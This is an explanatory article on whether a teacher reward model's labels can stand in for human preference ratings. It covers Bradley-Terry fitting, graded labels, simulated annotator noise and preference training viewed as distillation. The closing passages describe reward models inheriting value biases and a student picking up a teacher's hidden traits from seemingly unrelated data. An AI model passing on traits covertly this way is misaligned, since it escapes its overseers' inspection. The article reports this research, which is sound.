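# Can Labels from a Teacher Reward Model Stand In for Human Ratings in Reward Learning Research?

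## Reward learning from preferences, and where a teacher model replaces people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that train a computer system on people's judgments of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, and a designer has to write the rule that determines the reward. This is easy for a video game, which already has a score. A household robot or a chatbot has none, and a formula invented by a designer tends to have loopholes that the agent learns to exploit. RLHF uses human judgments instead of such a formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two research groups that independently proposed in 2011 to infer an agent's objective from comparisons between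 behaviours. RLHF is now a common stage in training large language models.

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so many studies of RLHF use none. Instead, a program or another model produces the judgments, and the researchers train on this synthetic feedback as they would on people's answers. There are good reasons to do this, but readers usually want to know how learning from people works, which such a study doesn't measure directly.

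### From choices to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that most later work follows. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better clip in each pair. With a language model, a person instead reads two responses the model wrote to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good people would find the response. They then train the policy, the model that writes the responses, to produce text that gets high numbers. The cycle can then repeat, with people comparing new pairs of responses from the improved policy.

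Reward learning uses a reward model between the people and the agent because people cannot give feedback fast enough to keep up with training. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair, and each experiment took between thirty minutes and five hours of their time. Their comparisons covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model supplied the feedback for the rest.

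Fitting it takes one assumption. A reward model gives each response a number of its own, while the data hold only choices between two responses, so something has to connect the numbers to the choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x. The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂, and σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work on the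 same principle, since the difference in Elo points between two players gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

Training then adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the recorded choices. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss,

L = −Σᵢ ( zᵢ log σ(dᵢ) + (1 − zᵢ) log σ(−dᵢ) )

where i runs over the pairs in the dataset, dᵢ is the reward of the first response in pair i minus the reward of the second, and zᵢ is the label: 1 if the person chose the first response, 0 if the person chose the second. Suppose the current rewards differ by 1 in favour of the first response. If the person did choose it, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the person chose the other one, the pair adds 1.31, and training pushes the two rewards towards each other and eventually past.

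The Bradley-Terry model implies that people almost never pick the worse response when the other is much better, which is a fairly strong claim about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this of their own contractors, so they fitted the rewards on the assumption that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right choice is.

### Grades of preference

A choice between two responses omits much of what a reader could report. For Meta's Llama 3 language models, annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen response, on four grades: significantly better, better, slightly better and marginally better. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers trained on the pairs with the top two grades and discarded the rest. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five-point scales with a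 tie in the middle and eight-point scales without one. In the eight-point case, too, the developers reduced the answers to a simple choice before training the reward model.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that dropping ties and near-ties loses samples, and that merging "better" with "slightly better" loses information. They instead keep the grades and define ordinal feedback as a label that takes one of m values z₁ < z₂ < … < zₘ, all from 0 to 1. Each value stands for the probability that the first response is better. The ordinary two-way choice is the case m = 2, with the values 0 and 1. A scale with a tie has the values 0, 0.5 and 1.

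The loss above works unchanged when z is a fraction, but a graded label affects the rewards differently from a label of 0 or 1. With z = 1, the loss keeps falling however large the difference between the two rewards becomes. With z = 0.75, it is lowest at a difference of about 1.1, where the Bradley-Terry probability is also 0.75, and a larger difference raises the loss. A tie pushes the two rewards toward being equal. Christiano and colleagues treated ties this way in 2017 and left out any pair that a contractor could not compare.

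It is still unclear which number a phrase like "slightly better" should stand for. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the first response. Whether annotators can judge such a percentage is a question about people that algebra can't answer.

### Three substitutes for a person

The oldest substitute is a scripted teacher, a program that uses a simulated task's own reward function to label behaviour. Christiano and colleagues used one alongside their contractors. When the agent requested a comparison, the program immediately picked whichever clip had earned the higher reward in the game or simulation. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) considered a flawless teacher unrealistic, so they added faults to the one in *B-Pref*, their benchmark for this kind of learning. Their program can choose at random with probabilities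 that follow the Bradley-Terry model, weight the end of a clip more than the beginning, flip one label in ten, declare a tie when the clips' total rewards are close, or skip a pair in which neither clip earns much reward. *RIME* (2024), a paper on learning from noisy preferences, uses nearly the same list. Lee and colleagues switched on one fault at a time to isolate its effect, and they concede that perhaps no single fault matches how a person behaves.

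Scripted teachers need a task with a score, and open-ended writing has none. For language models, researchers instead use a teacher reward model, which is an already trained reward model whose scores they convert into labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the best-known example. Its teacher had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. The researchers trained student reward models on those labels, ranging in size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They also treated the teacher's score as the true measure of quality, and a teacher used this way is called a "gold" reward model.

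The third option is to give a general-purpose language model, such as GPT-4, both responses and written instructions for judging them. The model picks the better one without scoring each response. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built thirteen simulated annotators this way, using different models, prompts and worked examples, and then reversed a quarter of the verdicts at random to imitate the variability of human judgments.

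These substitutes differ in how closely they reflect human judgment. A scripted teacher reflects none beyond the designer's choice of a score. A teacher reward model is usually trained on earlier choices that particular people made about particular texts, and its labels include its own errors. A prompted language model's judgments depend on all of its training and on the wording of its instructions. The last two can also disagree. When the Llama 3 developers graded candidate training examples both with their reward model and by prompting Llama, the two sets of scores often disagreed. They were filtering single examples, not comparing pairs, but the result is a reason not to treat "AI feedback" as one thing.

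### Making a product and running an experiment

Developers use such labels and scores to build products. The Llama 3 team typically sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt, used the reward model to pick the best, and trained the next version on it. According to a chapter summary from the publisher Manning, the earliest large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF was Constitutional AI, in which a model revises and compares responses using a list of written principles. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF now skip human data and rely on AI feedback or off-the-shelf reward models. Labels used this way don't have to match those a human reader would give, as long as the finished product is good by some independent test.

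Using teacher labels needs defending when an experiment is about learning from people. Dubois and colleagues say the purpose of AlpacaFarm is to find out which algorithms and settings work on simulated data and apply those findings to training with real human feedback, not to train a good model on the simulated data itself. In a study like that, the labels stand in for human ratings, and if they are a poor substitute, the result can be wrong even though every model trained well.

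Researchers have three reasons to replace people with a teacher model, and money is the most obvious. Lambert puts the cost of a serious human dataset at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and his example of a small contract is about $500,000, with deliveries spread over some six weeks. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators cost $6 per thousand labels, which Dubois and colleagues estimate is fifty times cheaper than people. That implies roughly $300 per thousand for human crowdworkers, and so about $30,000 for a dataset the size of the one in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A well-funded group could pay that once, but it could hardly pay again for every change of design, as methods research requires. Lambert adds in his course slides (*Lecture 7*) that synthetic data opened such experiments to everyone who couldn't afford human data.

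Repeatability matters as much. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them, so an outsider cannot rerun the human part of the work. A published reward model gives the same scores to anyone who downloads it. It can also label the same pair under several schemes without its earlier labels affecting the later ones. Liu and colleagues relied on this when they had one reward model label a single collection of pairs at four levels of detail, from a plain choice to an exact probability. With people, each version would have required a new round of annotation, and any difference between the rounds could have come from the annotators. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues criticize relying on synthetic feedback alone, but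 they still want it at the core of any evaluation because it makes comparisons between methods cheap, consistent and fair.

The last reason to use synthetic feedback, and the hardest to replace, is that it comes with a known right answer. Nobody can look up a person's reward function, as Lee and colleagues note, so a study with human labels can never check directly how close the learned reward came to the truth. With a scripted teacher, researchers can make this check because they wrote the true reward function beforehand. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) generated preferences from a reward function hidden from the learning algorithm, and tested whether each of two theories of human choice could recover that function when the theory was correct by construction. It then turned to preferences from real people. With a teacher reward model, the teacher's score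 counts as the truth only because the study defines it that way.

Removing people provides all three advantages but also creates the difficulty. Lee and colleagues found that the two leading algorithms they tested did fairly well when a scripted teacher gave correct labels, but often did poorly when it could give wrong ones. An algorithm's measured performance therefore depended on the kind of labeller being simulated. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues accept that researchers can use synthetic feedback to measure how many labels a method needs or how well the trained agent performs, but think it is insufficient by itself because real labellers tire, misunderstand the task and contradict one another.

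When a teacher model supplies the labels in a study, some of the study's conclusions might still hold if people had given the labels, while others might not. Liu and colleagues, for example, conclude that finer grades improve reward learning, and they also draw advice from their framework on how to instruct human annotators. Read narrowly, the first conclusion concerns a loss function and labels with known statistical properties, and a teacher reward model can produce such labels. The advice works only if human annotators use a finer scale in the way the theory assumes.

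## How a teacher's scores become ordinal labels

A teacher reward model scores each response separately, so researchers need a procedure to convert two scores into a grade such as "slightly better". Most studies turn the scores into a probability in the same way but differ in how they turn the probability into a label. No annotator takes part in either step, and both involve choices that affect how noisy the labels look.

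### From two scores to a probability

Call the teacher's scores for the two responses r₁ and r₂. Researchers subtract one from the other, divide the difference by a temperature T, and apply the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model:

z = σ((r₁ − r₂) / T)

They read z as the probability that the first response is better. Suppose the first response scores 5.65 points more than the second. With T = 1, z is 0.996. With T = 20/3, the scaled gap is about 0.85 and z is 0.7. The larger T doesn't change which response ranks higher, but it turns a strong preference into a mild one.

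The value 20/3 comes from Liu and colleagues. Without a temperature, most of their teacher's probabilities were close to 1, which they thought unrealistic because people often disagree about such pairs. They found many pairs with only a weak preference in two public datasets with graded preferences, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. They then chose T so that the most common probabilities were between about 0.6 and 0.7. The strength of their simulated annotator's preferences therefore depends partly on a value they picked by hand.

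### Four labelling rules

The simplest rule always marks the higher-scoring response as better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* labelled its pairs this way. The temperature has no effect, since dividing by a positive number can't change which score is higher. The labels always match the teacher's ranking, but a pair with z = 0.51 gets the same label as a pair with z = 0.99.

Drawing the label at random, as 1 with probability z and 0 otherwise, keeps some of that information. A single label is weak evidence of the size of the gap, but the labels of many pairs with z near 0.7 average about 0.7. The drawback is that about three in ten of those labels contradict the teacher's own ranking.

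Researchers can also cut the score gap at fixed thresholds, for example by calling every pair with a small gap a tie. If the thresholds assign each pair to its nearest grade, a pair with z = 0.7 becomes a tie on the scale 0, 0.5, 1, which is 0.2 too low. On the scale 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 it becomes 0.8, which is 0.1 too high. Because this method has no randomness, labelling the pair again gives the same error.

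Random rounding avoids the systematic error. It picks one of the two grades on either side of z, with probabilities that make the average label equal z. On the three-grade scale, a pair with z = 0.7 is labeled a tie 60% of the time and a 1 40% of the time. On the five-grade scale, it is labeled 0.8 two-thirds of the time and 0.5 one-third of the time. If the only grades are 0 and 1, random rounding is the same as the weighted coin. Liu and colleagues used random rounding for all their graded labels and compared the results with training on z itself as a soft label.

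### Marginal unbiasedness

Random rounding satisfies the one assumption that Liu and colleagues make about labels. They nickname it "wisdom of the crowd", and it is the condition called marginal unbiasedness here:

E[Z | x, y₁, y₂] = P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x)

Z is the label, and the right-hand side is the share of the population that prefers the first response. Each annotator is drawn at random from that population and doesn't have to know the share, but the labels must average out to it. Liu and colleagues compare this to Francis Galton's account of a contest in which 787 guesses at the weight of an ox averaged 1,197 pounds, when the ox weighed 1,198. The average must also be the same whichever grades annotators can use, so adding a "tied" option must not change it. Whether people label like this is an empirical question. With a teacher reward model, the assumption holds by construction, but only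 because the teacher's z replaces the population's share.

Theorem 3.2 in their paper shows that such labels exist for every scale whose grades lie on both sides of z. Take any grade a below z and any grade b above it, and set

P(Z = b) = (z − a) / (b − a),  P(Z = a) = (b − z) / (b − a)

The average of this label is z. By the theorem's converse, every labelling rule that satisfies the assumption is a mixture of two-grade rules of this kind.

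The theorem doesn't require a and b to be the grades nearest to z. On a five-grade scale, an annotator who used only the two extreme grades could still be unbiased, but the labels would be exactly as noisy as plain choices. Using the nearest grades was a design choice in the experiment, and it gives the least noise the scale allows.

### How much noise each scale leaves

The variance of the label, meaning its average squared distance from z, measures this noise. A label rounded to a or b is (b − z) away from z with probability (z − a) / (b − a), and (z − a) away with probability (b − z) / (b − a). Therefore

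Var(Z) = [(b − z)²(z − a) + (z − a)²(b − z)] / (b − a) = (b − z)(z − a)

The last step works because the two terms share the factor (b − z)(z − a), and what remains adds up to b − a. For the pair with z = 0.7, the results are:

| Available grades | Label the pair receives | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 (70%) or 0 (30%) | 0.21 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 (40%) or 0.5 (60%) | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.8 (67%) or 0.5 (33%) | 0.02 |
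| Soft label | 0.7 (always) | 0 |

Every row has the same teacher, the same two scores and the same probability. Only the rounding differs, so in this procedure the labelling rule itself makes finer grades less noisy. The procedure leaves out how a person might react to getting five options instead of two, such as by thinking harder about the pair or using the middle grades carelessly.

Coarser labels can be made from finer ones by adding randomness. Whenever the five-grade label is 0.8, replacing it with 1 (probability 0.6) or 0.5 (probability 0.4) gives exactly the distribution in the three-grade row. Replacing each remaining tie with 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss then gives the two-grade label. Neither step adds information about the responses. Liu and colleagues call this relation "hierarchical expectation" and prove that a soft label has it to every unbiased label, and that every unbiased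 label has it to a two-grade one.

A scale with more grades can still produce a noisier label for a particular pair. If z is exactly 0.5, the scale 0, 0.5, 1 includes that value, so the variance is zero. The scale 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1 has more grades but no tie, and its variance there is 0.0625. The steady improvement down the table depends on each scale containing all the grades of the one above it.

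This kind of noise matters only because datasets are finite. The cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so all unbiased labels produce the same loss on average, and with unlimited pairs they would all favour the same rewards. With limited pairs, the student also fits some of the random noise in the labels. Liu and colleagues report that finer labels trained better students, as one would expect from this argument.

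### Temperature as a noise setting

With the weighted coin, a label contradicts the teacher with probability 1 − z when the first response scores higher, and this probability rises with the temperature. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that doubling the temperature is equivalent to halving every score gap, so a pair that gets the correct label 90% of the time at T = 1 gets it only 75% of the time at T = 2. Labels are close to fair coin tosses at a very high temperature and nearly always favor the higher-scoring response at a very low one.

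Researchers can therefore choose an error rate first and look for the temperature that produces it. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this with an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model for each of two tasks. They labelled a sample of 1,000 pairs and raised the temperature in steps of 0.01 until the labels contradicted the gold model at the target rate. An error rate of 20% required a temperature of 0.9 for summaries of Reddit posts and 0.53 for dialogue replies, while 40% required 3.9 and 2.45 respectively. Temperature alone is therefore a poor guide to the error rate, which also depends on how far apart the teacher's scores tend to be.

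Some papers report the inverse, β = 1/T, and call it rationality or annotation quality. In *DxHF*, a study of an interface for comparing long texts, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) varied β from 0 (random choice) to 10, which they describe as close to fully rational.

The choice of β can decide which method wins an experiment. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, used gold reward models as annotators and varied β from 0.5 to 10, which lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%. They compared standard Bradley-Terry training with a classifier that predicts separately for each response whether it would win. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifier held up better as errors increased. Sun and colleagues consider this range realistic for human annotators, but each method does better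 in part of it. Choosing a method for human labels would therefore require knowing where people fall in the range and whether their errors follow the same curve.

By the same reasoning, the two-grade labels of Liu and colleagues should contradict the teacher roughly a quarter of the time, while their soft labels never do. Random rounding to three grades turns a pair with z above 0.5 into a tie with probability 2(1 − z), which is twice the chance that its two-grade label favors the lower-scoring response. Liu and colleagues tuned T = 20/3 partly so that about half of the three-grade labels would be ties. A lower temperature would have made contradictions rarer.

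### Teachers that make mistakes on purpose

The scripted teachers in *B-Pref* use the same ingredients and add a few more. Lee and colleagues wrote one program that first decides whether to skip the pair, then whether to declare a tie, and only then draws a winner and perhaps reverses the answer. Each named teacher in the benchmark is a setting of this program:

| Teacher | What differs from the flawless teacher |
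|---|---|
| Oracle | Nothing: the clip with the higher total always wins |
| Stoc | Draws the winner at a temperature of 1 |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of answers, whatever the gap |
| Skip | Discards pairs in which both clips earn little |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the totals are close |
| Myopic | Multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each step before the end of the clip |

In the 50-step clips that Lee and colleagues used for walking tasks, the Myopic teacher gives the first step less than 1% of the weight it gives the last.

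Reward scales differ between tasks, so the benchmark counts two clips as tied if their total rewards differ by less than 10% of the current agent's average total over the same number of steps. If that average rises from 20 to 40 as the agent improves, the threshold rises from 2 to 4, so a pair of clips that was not a tie earlier can count as one later. The Stoc teacher's temperature is 1 in every task, with no adjustment for reward scale, so the teacher makes fewer errors where rewards are larger.

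The Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the flawless one in training a four-legged robot to walk. None of the three draws labels at random, so less sampling noise can't explain the advantage. A tie grade may also help learning in some other way.

Gao and colleagues doubt that several of these teachers suit text. They argue that readers don't usually judge a text by its last part and that annotators usually can't declare ties, though Lambert describes rating scales with a tie in the middle. Gao and colleagues replaced these teachers with three kinds of error: reversing labels at a constant rate, sampling labels at a chosen temperature, and adding random noise to the scores before picking the higher one. The last two produce more errors when the scores are close.

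Sun and colleagues generalize this idea. They assume that the chance of a correct label starts at one half and rises with the score gap, with the logistic curve as one example. This assumption rules out annotators who are wrong more often than right on close pairs.

Later work on simulated robots includes such annotators. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) start from a flawless scripted teacher and reverse its answer with probability N, which can differ from pair to pair. A constant N gives the Mistake teacher. In their "margin-dependent" version, N is 1 for every pair whose gap is below a threshold and 0 for the rest, and they set the threshold so that 10% to 40% of the labels are reversed. This teacher gets every close pair wrong, whereas a weighted coin is still right half the time when the scores are equal.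 The student's reward model predicts the gap, so the errors fall on the pairs the student is least certain about. Other versions make errors more likely when two clips look alike, or tie them to the size of the forces at the robot's joints.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether the kind of error matters. Gao and colleagues trained language models directly on the labels, without a student reward model, and found that the three kinds of error did similar harm at the same error rate. Li and colleagues tested the method from *RIME*, which tries to detect and remove wrong labels, and found that some errors tied to features of the clips hurt it badly. In most of their settings, a method without such a filter could do better. But Gao and colleagues also found that filtering their data by confidence helped only with certain kinds of error. Together, the results suggest that the kind of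 error matters most for methods that try to detect wrong labels. For those methods, adjusting the temperature to match a human error rate isn't enough to make a simulated annotator realistic.

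## Why training on a teacher's labels is a form of knowledge distillation

The labels' information about which response is better comes from the teacher's scores, even if a study adds errors to the labels. Training a model on another model's outputs is called knowledge distillation, and researchers were doing it long before chatbots had reward models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the name and the usual version of the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with showing earlier that one small model can acquire what a large ensemble (a group of models whose predictions are averaged) has learned.

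A large model may be accurate but require too much computation to serve many users, so Hinton and colleagues trained a small model to reproduce a large one's predictions. An ordinary label for a picture of a handwritten 2 identifies only the digit. The large model gives a probability for every digit, and these probabilities vary between pictures because one 2 may look a little like a 3 and another a little like a 7. The small model learned to match these probabilities, called soft targets. Many were too close to 0 or 1 to influence training much, so the researchers first divided the large model's raw scores by a temperature to make the probabilities less extreme. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained on ordinary labels alone and 74 when it also learned to match the soft targets, compared with 67 for the large network.

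### What the student converges to

Training on preference labels from a teacher has the same structure. Let z be the teacher's probability that the first response is better. Let p = σ(d) be the student's probability, where d is the difference between the student's two rewards. Suppose the label Z is unbiased, so that it averages z. The cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so its average over the possible labels is

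E[loss] = −z log p − (1 − z) log(1 − p) = H(z) + KL(z ‖ p)

with

H(z) = −z log z − (1 − z) log(1 − z)

KL(z ‖ p) = z log(z/p) + (1 − z) log((1 − z)/(1 − p))

The first term, the entropy, measures how uncertain the preference is. It depends only on the teacher, so training can reduce only the second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the student's probability is from the teacher's, and is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise.

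For a pair with z = 0.7, the lowest average loss a student can reach is the entropy, 0.611. A student that has learned nothing and predicts 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. If a student has learned which item is more likely to be preferred but predicts 0.9, its average loss is 0.765, higher than if it had predicted 0.5.

The best student therefore has p = z on every pair. Two different inputs to the logistic function never give the same output, so equal probabilities imply equal score gaps. Writing s for the student's reward and r for the teacher's,

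s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂) = (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / T

Now pick any one response y₀ to the prompt as a reference point and compare every other response with it:

s(x, y) = r(x, y) / T + c(x),  where c(x) = s(x, y₀) − r(x, y₀) / T

The constant c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in every comparison and preference data cannot determine it. Apart from that constant, the best student's scores are the teacher's scores divided by T. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), a theoretical paper on training language models from preferences, uses the term "preference distillation" for a closely related method, in which a language model learns directly from the preference probabilities of a learned reward model.

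The division by T departs slightly from the original method. Hinton and colleagues used the same temperature for both models during training, so the small model could recover the large one's scores at their original scale. Liu and colleagues use no temperature in the student's loss, so with their T of 20/3, the ideal student's score gaps are only 15% of the teacher's. The smaller gaps don't affect accuracy, but they would matter if someone then trained a policy on the student's rewards with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, because dividing all rewards by 20/3 has the same effect as making that penalty 20/3 times as strong.

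At such small gaps the logistic function is nearly a straight line, σ(u) ≈ 1/2 + u/4, so training on soft labels at this temperature is close to an ordinary regression of the student's score gaps on the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues similarly showed that, at high temperatures, their own method reduces to minimizing the squared difference between the two models' scores.

The derivation holds only if the labels are unbiased. Labels that always mark the higher-scoring response as better, as in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, are biased. Students trained on them learn how the teacher ranks responses but not how far apart it scores them.

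### Where the likeness is loose

A soft label for a pair of responses carries much less information than a soft target for a picture. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network on a large network's soft targets for pictures of digits, leaving out every 3. After they adjusted the one parameter that controls how readily the small network answers "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. A preference pair has only two possible outcomes, so a label of 0.7 for one response already implies 0.3 for the other. The student learns from the label how strongly the teacher prefers a response, but not whether that response is more accurate, more polite or merely longer.

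The labels also cover few of the comparisons the equations describe. If a prompt has one pair of responses, its label constrains one score gap, and the student's rewards for all other responses to that prompt depend on how it generalizes from other training data. Graded labels weaken the link further, since a single rounded label can be far from z.

Hinton and colleagues report that a small model typically can't match its soft targets exactly, and that the best temperature depends on how small the model is. With 300 or more units in each layer of the digit network, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well. With 30 units, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better. Liu and colleagues' teacher has 27 billion parameters and their students have one or two billion, so the students probably can't match the teacher's labels exactly.

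Hinton and colleagues found that when a small model could not match its teacher exactly, it helped for the model to err toward the correct answer, so they added a term for the true labels to the loss. A student trained only on a teacher's preference labels has no such term, so when the teacher disagrees with people, nothing in the loss moves the student toward the human judgment.

### How much a soft label is worth

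For a pair with z = 0.7, labels of 0 or 1 have a variance of 0.21, so the average of n of them has a standard error of √(0.21/n). Reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes

n = 0.21 / 0.05² = 84

labels of that one pair. A soft label gives the number exactly, once. Randomly rounded labels, with their lower variances, would take 24 on the three-grade scale and eight on the five-grade scale.

A single person cannot supply a soft label of this kind, because nobody knows what share of the population agrees with them. To estimate that share from plain choices, a study would have to ask 84 people about the same pair. This would cost about $25 per pair, since AlpacaFarm's figures imply a rate of roughly $300 per thousand human labels. A teacher reward model computes the soft label from its two scores for the pair.

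In practice the advantage is smaller than 84 to 1, because a student fits one function to thousands of pairs. Errors in the labels of similar pairs therefore partly cancel out. Hinton and colleagues still found a large effect in speech recognition. A network trained on all their data classified 58.9% of short sound segments correctly. Trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels, it reached 44.5% before it began to overfit, that is, to learn quirks of its training examples that didn't hold for new ones. With soft targets on the same 3%, it reached 57.0%.

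Those soft targets came from a network trained on the full dataset, so the experiment used the other 97% indirectly. A teacher reward model's soft labels are likewise informative because the teacher has already learned from many preference pairs. A study that counts only the student's training pairs leaves out that earlier data.

### The complexity theorem

Liu and colleagues turn the advantage of finer labels into a theorem about Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit pure noise. Give every training pair a random sign εᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal chances. Then search the whole class of possible students for the one whose losses best line up with the signs. The complexity is how well this works on average:

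Rad = (1/n) E[ sup_h Σᵢ εᵢ ℓ(Zᵢ, h(xᵢ, yᵢ₁, yᵢ₂)) ]

Here n is the number of pairs, h runs over the possible students, ℓ is the loss, and "sup" means the largest value any student can reach. The signs are unrelated to the responses, so a high value means that the class of students is flexible enough to fit patterns where none exist.

If adding randomness to one set of unbiased labels produces a coarser set, then by the theorem the finer set never has the higher complexity. Soft labels therefore have the lowest complexity, labels of 0 and 1 have the highest, and any other unbiased scale falls between them. The proof starts from the sum above, which is linear in the labels for a given student. The largest of many linear functions is convex, meaning that it never bends downward, and by Jensen's inequality, adding random spread to the input of a convex function can't lower its average output.

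In a small example with a single pair and a student that can answer only p = 0.3 or p = 0.7, the student's complexity for a label Z is 0.42 × |2Z − 1|. Labels of 0 and 1 always give 0.42, while a soft label of 0.7 gives 0.17. Three-grade labels also average 0.17, because 60% of them are ties, and for a tie the two answers have the same loss. The entire reduction here therefore comes from moving from two grades to three. The theorem allows this, since it rules out an increase in complexity but doesn't guarantee a decrease.

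What a lower complexity implies for the student comes from a standard result that Liu and colleagues quote. With probability at least 1 − δ, every student in the class satisfies

expected loss ≤ training loss + 2 Rad + √(log(1/δ) / n)

Finer labels tighten the bound by lowering the middle term on the right. The bound is only an upper limit on the student's loss, so a student with a higher bound can still perform as well as, or better than, one with a lower bound. Standard versions of the bound also require the loss to stay within a fixed range, which cross-entropy does only if the size of the rewards is limited. The theorem gives a reason to expect finer labels to help, but measuring how much they help requires an experiment.

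The expected loss in the bound is also a loss on new labels of the same kind as the training labels. If a teacher reward model made the labels, a low expected loss means that the student predicts the teacher's labels well.

### An average over teachers, and a study with one

Liu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to distillation in general by separating bias from variance. The bias is the extra loss on the original labels caused by training toward the teacher's probabilities instead of the true ones. The variance is the part of the complexity that comes from noise in individual labels. Distillation adds some bias but reduces variance.

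For any teacher, training on its soft labels has a complexity no higher than training on 0/1 labels drawn at random from the same probabilities. The paper's experiment makes this comparison, so its result doesn't depend on whether the teacher matches human ratings.

Comparing distillation with the original labels takes a further assumption:

E_T[ȳ_T | x] = y_oracle(x)

In this formula, ȳ_T is the output of teacher T and y_oracle is the true probability. The average is over the teachers that other draws of the original labels and other random seeds could have produced. Liu and colleagues accept that a teacher is generally biased toward the particular labels it was trained on. They assume only that these biases cancel out across teachers.

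An experiment, however, uses a single teacher rather than an average over teachers. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the first response to some prompt, and that repeated training would produce teachers that output 0.5 half the time and 0.7 the other half. The assumption holds, since the average is 0.6. But if the researcher happens to download a teacher that outputs 0.7, every soft label for this pair is 0.7. Finer grades then bring the labels closer to 0.7, and more training data brings the student closer to 0.7, so lowering the variance doesn't correct the teacher's error.

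There is also evidence that some errors wouldn't cancel even over many teachers. Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model, the base model, on preference pairs. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work with two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based one had scored variations of "Love" highest and the Llama-based one variations of "Freedom". The same contrast appeared across 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best,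 with Llama-based models leaning toward words about individual achievement and Gemma-based ones toward words about relationships.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both families, Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. One dataset was the Skywork collection of about 77,000 pairs, which Liu and colleagues relabelled in their experiment and on which their teacher had already been trained. With this dataset, the difference between the families shrank early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without disappearing. With another dataset, substantially reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point.

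New labels and new seeds can't cancel a bias that every teacher from the same family shares. Christian and colleagues didn't compare the models' answers with people's, so their results don't show which family is closer to human values, but two families that disagree can't both be right. Most of their evidence comes from one-word answers, and the bias may matter less for the paragraph-long responses in preference datasets. Their evidence is still a direct reason to doubt the cancellation assumption, and it involves the same data used to train the teacher in question.

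### What students inherit

By the derivation above, a student that fits its labels well also copies the teacher's biases wherever they affect the labelled pairs. The student also starts with the biases of its own base model. Liu and colleagues used a Gemma-based teacher for one Gemma-based and one Llama-based student, so the Gemma-based student may have shared some of the teacher's biases before training.

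*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. A teacher that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers with no apparent connection to owls, and a student trained on those sequences came to prefer owls as well. Cloud and colleagues reported that this happened only when teacher and student shared the same base model.

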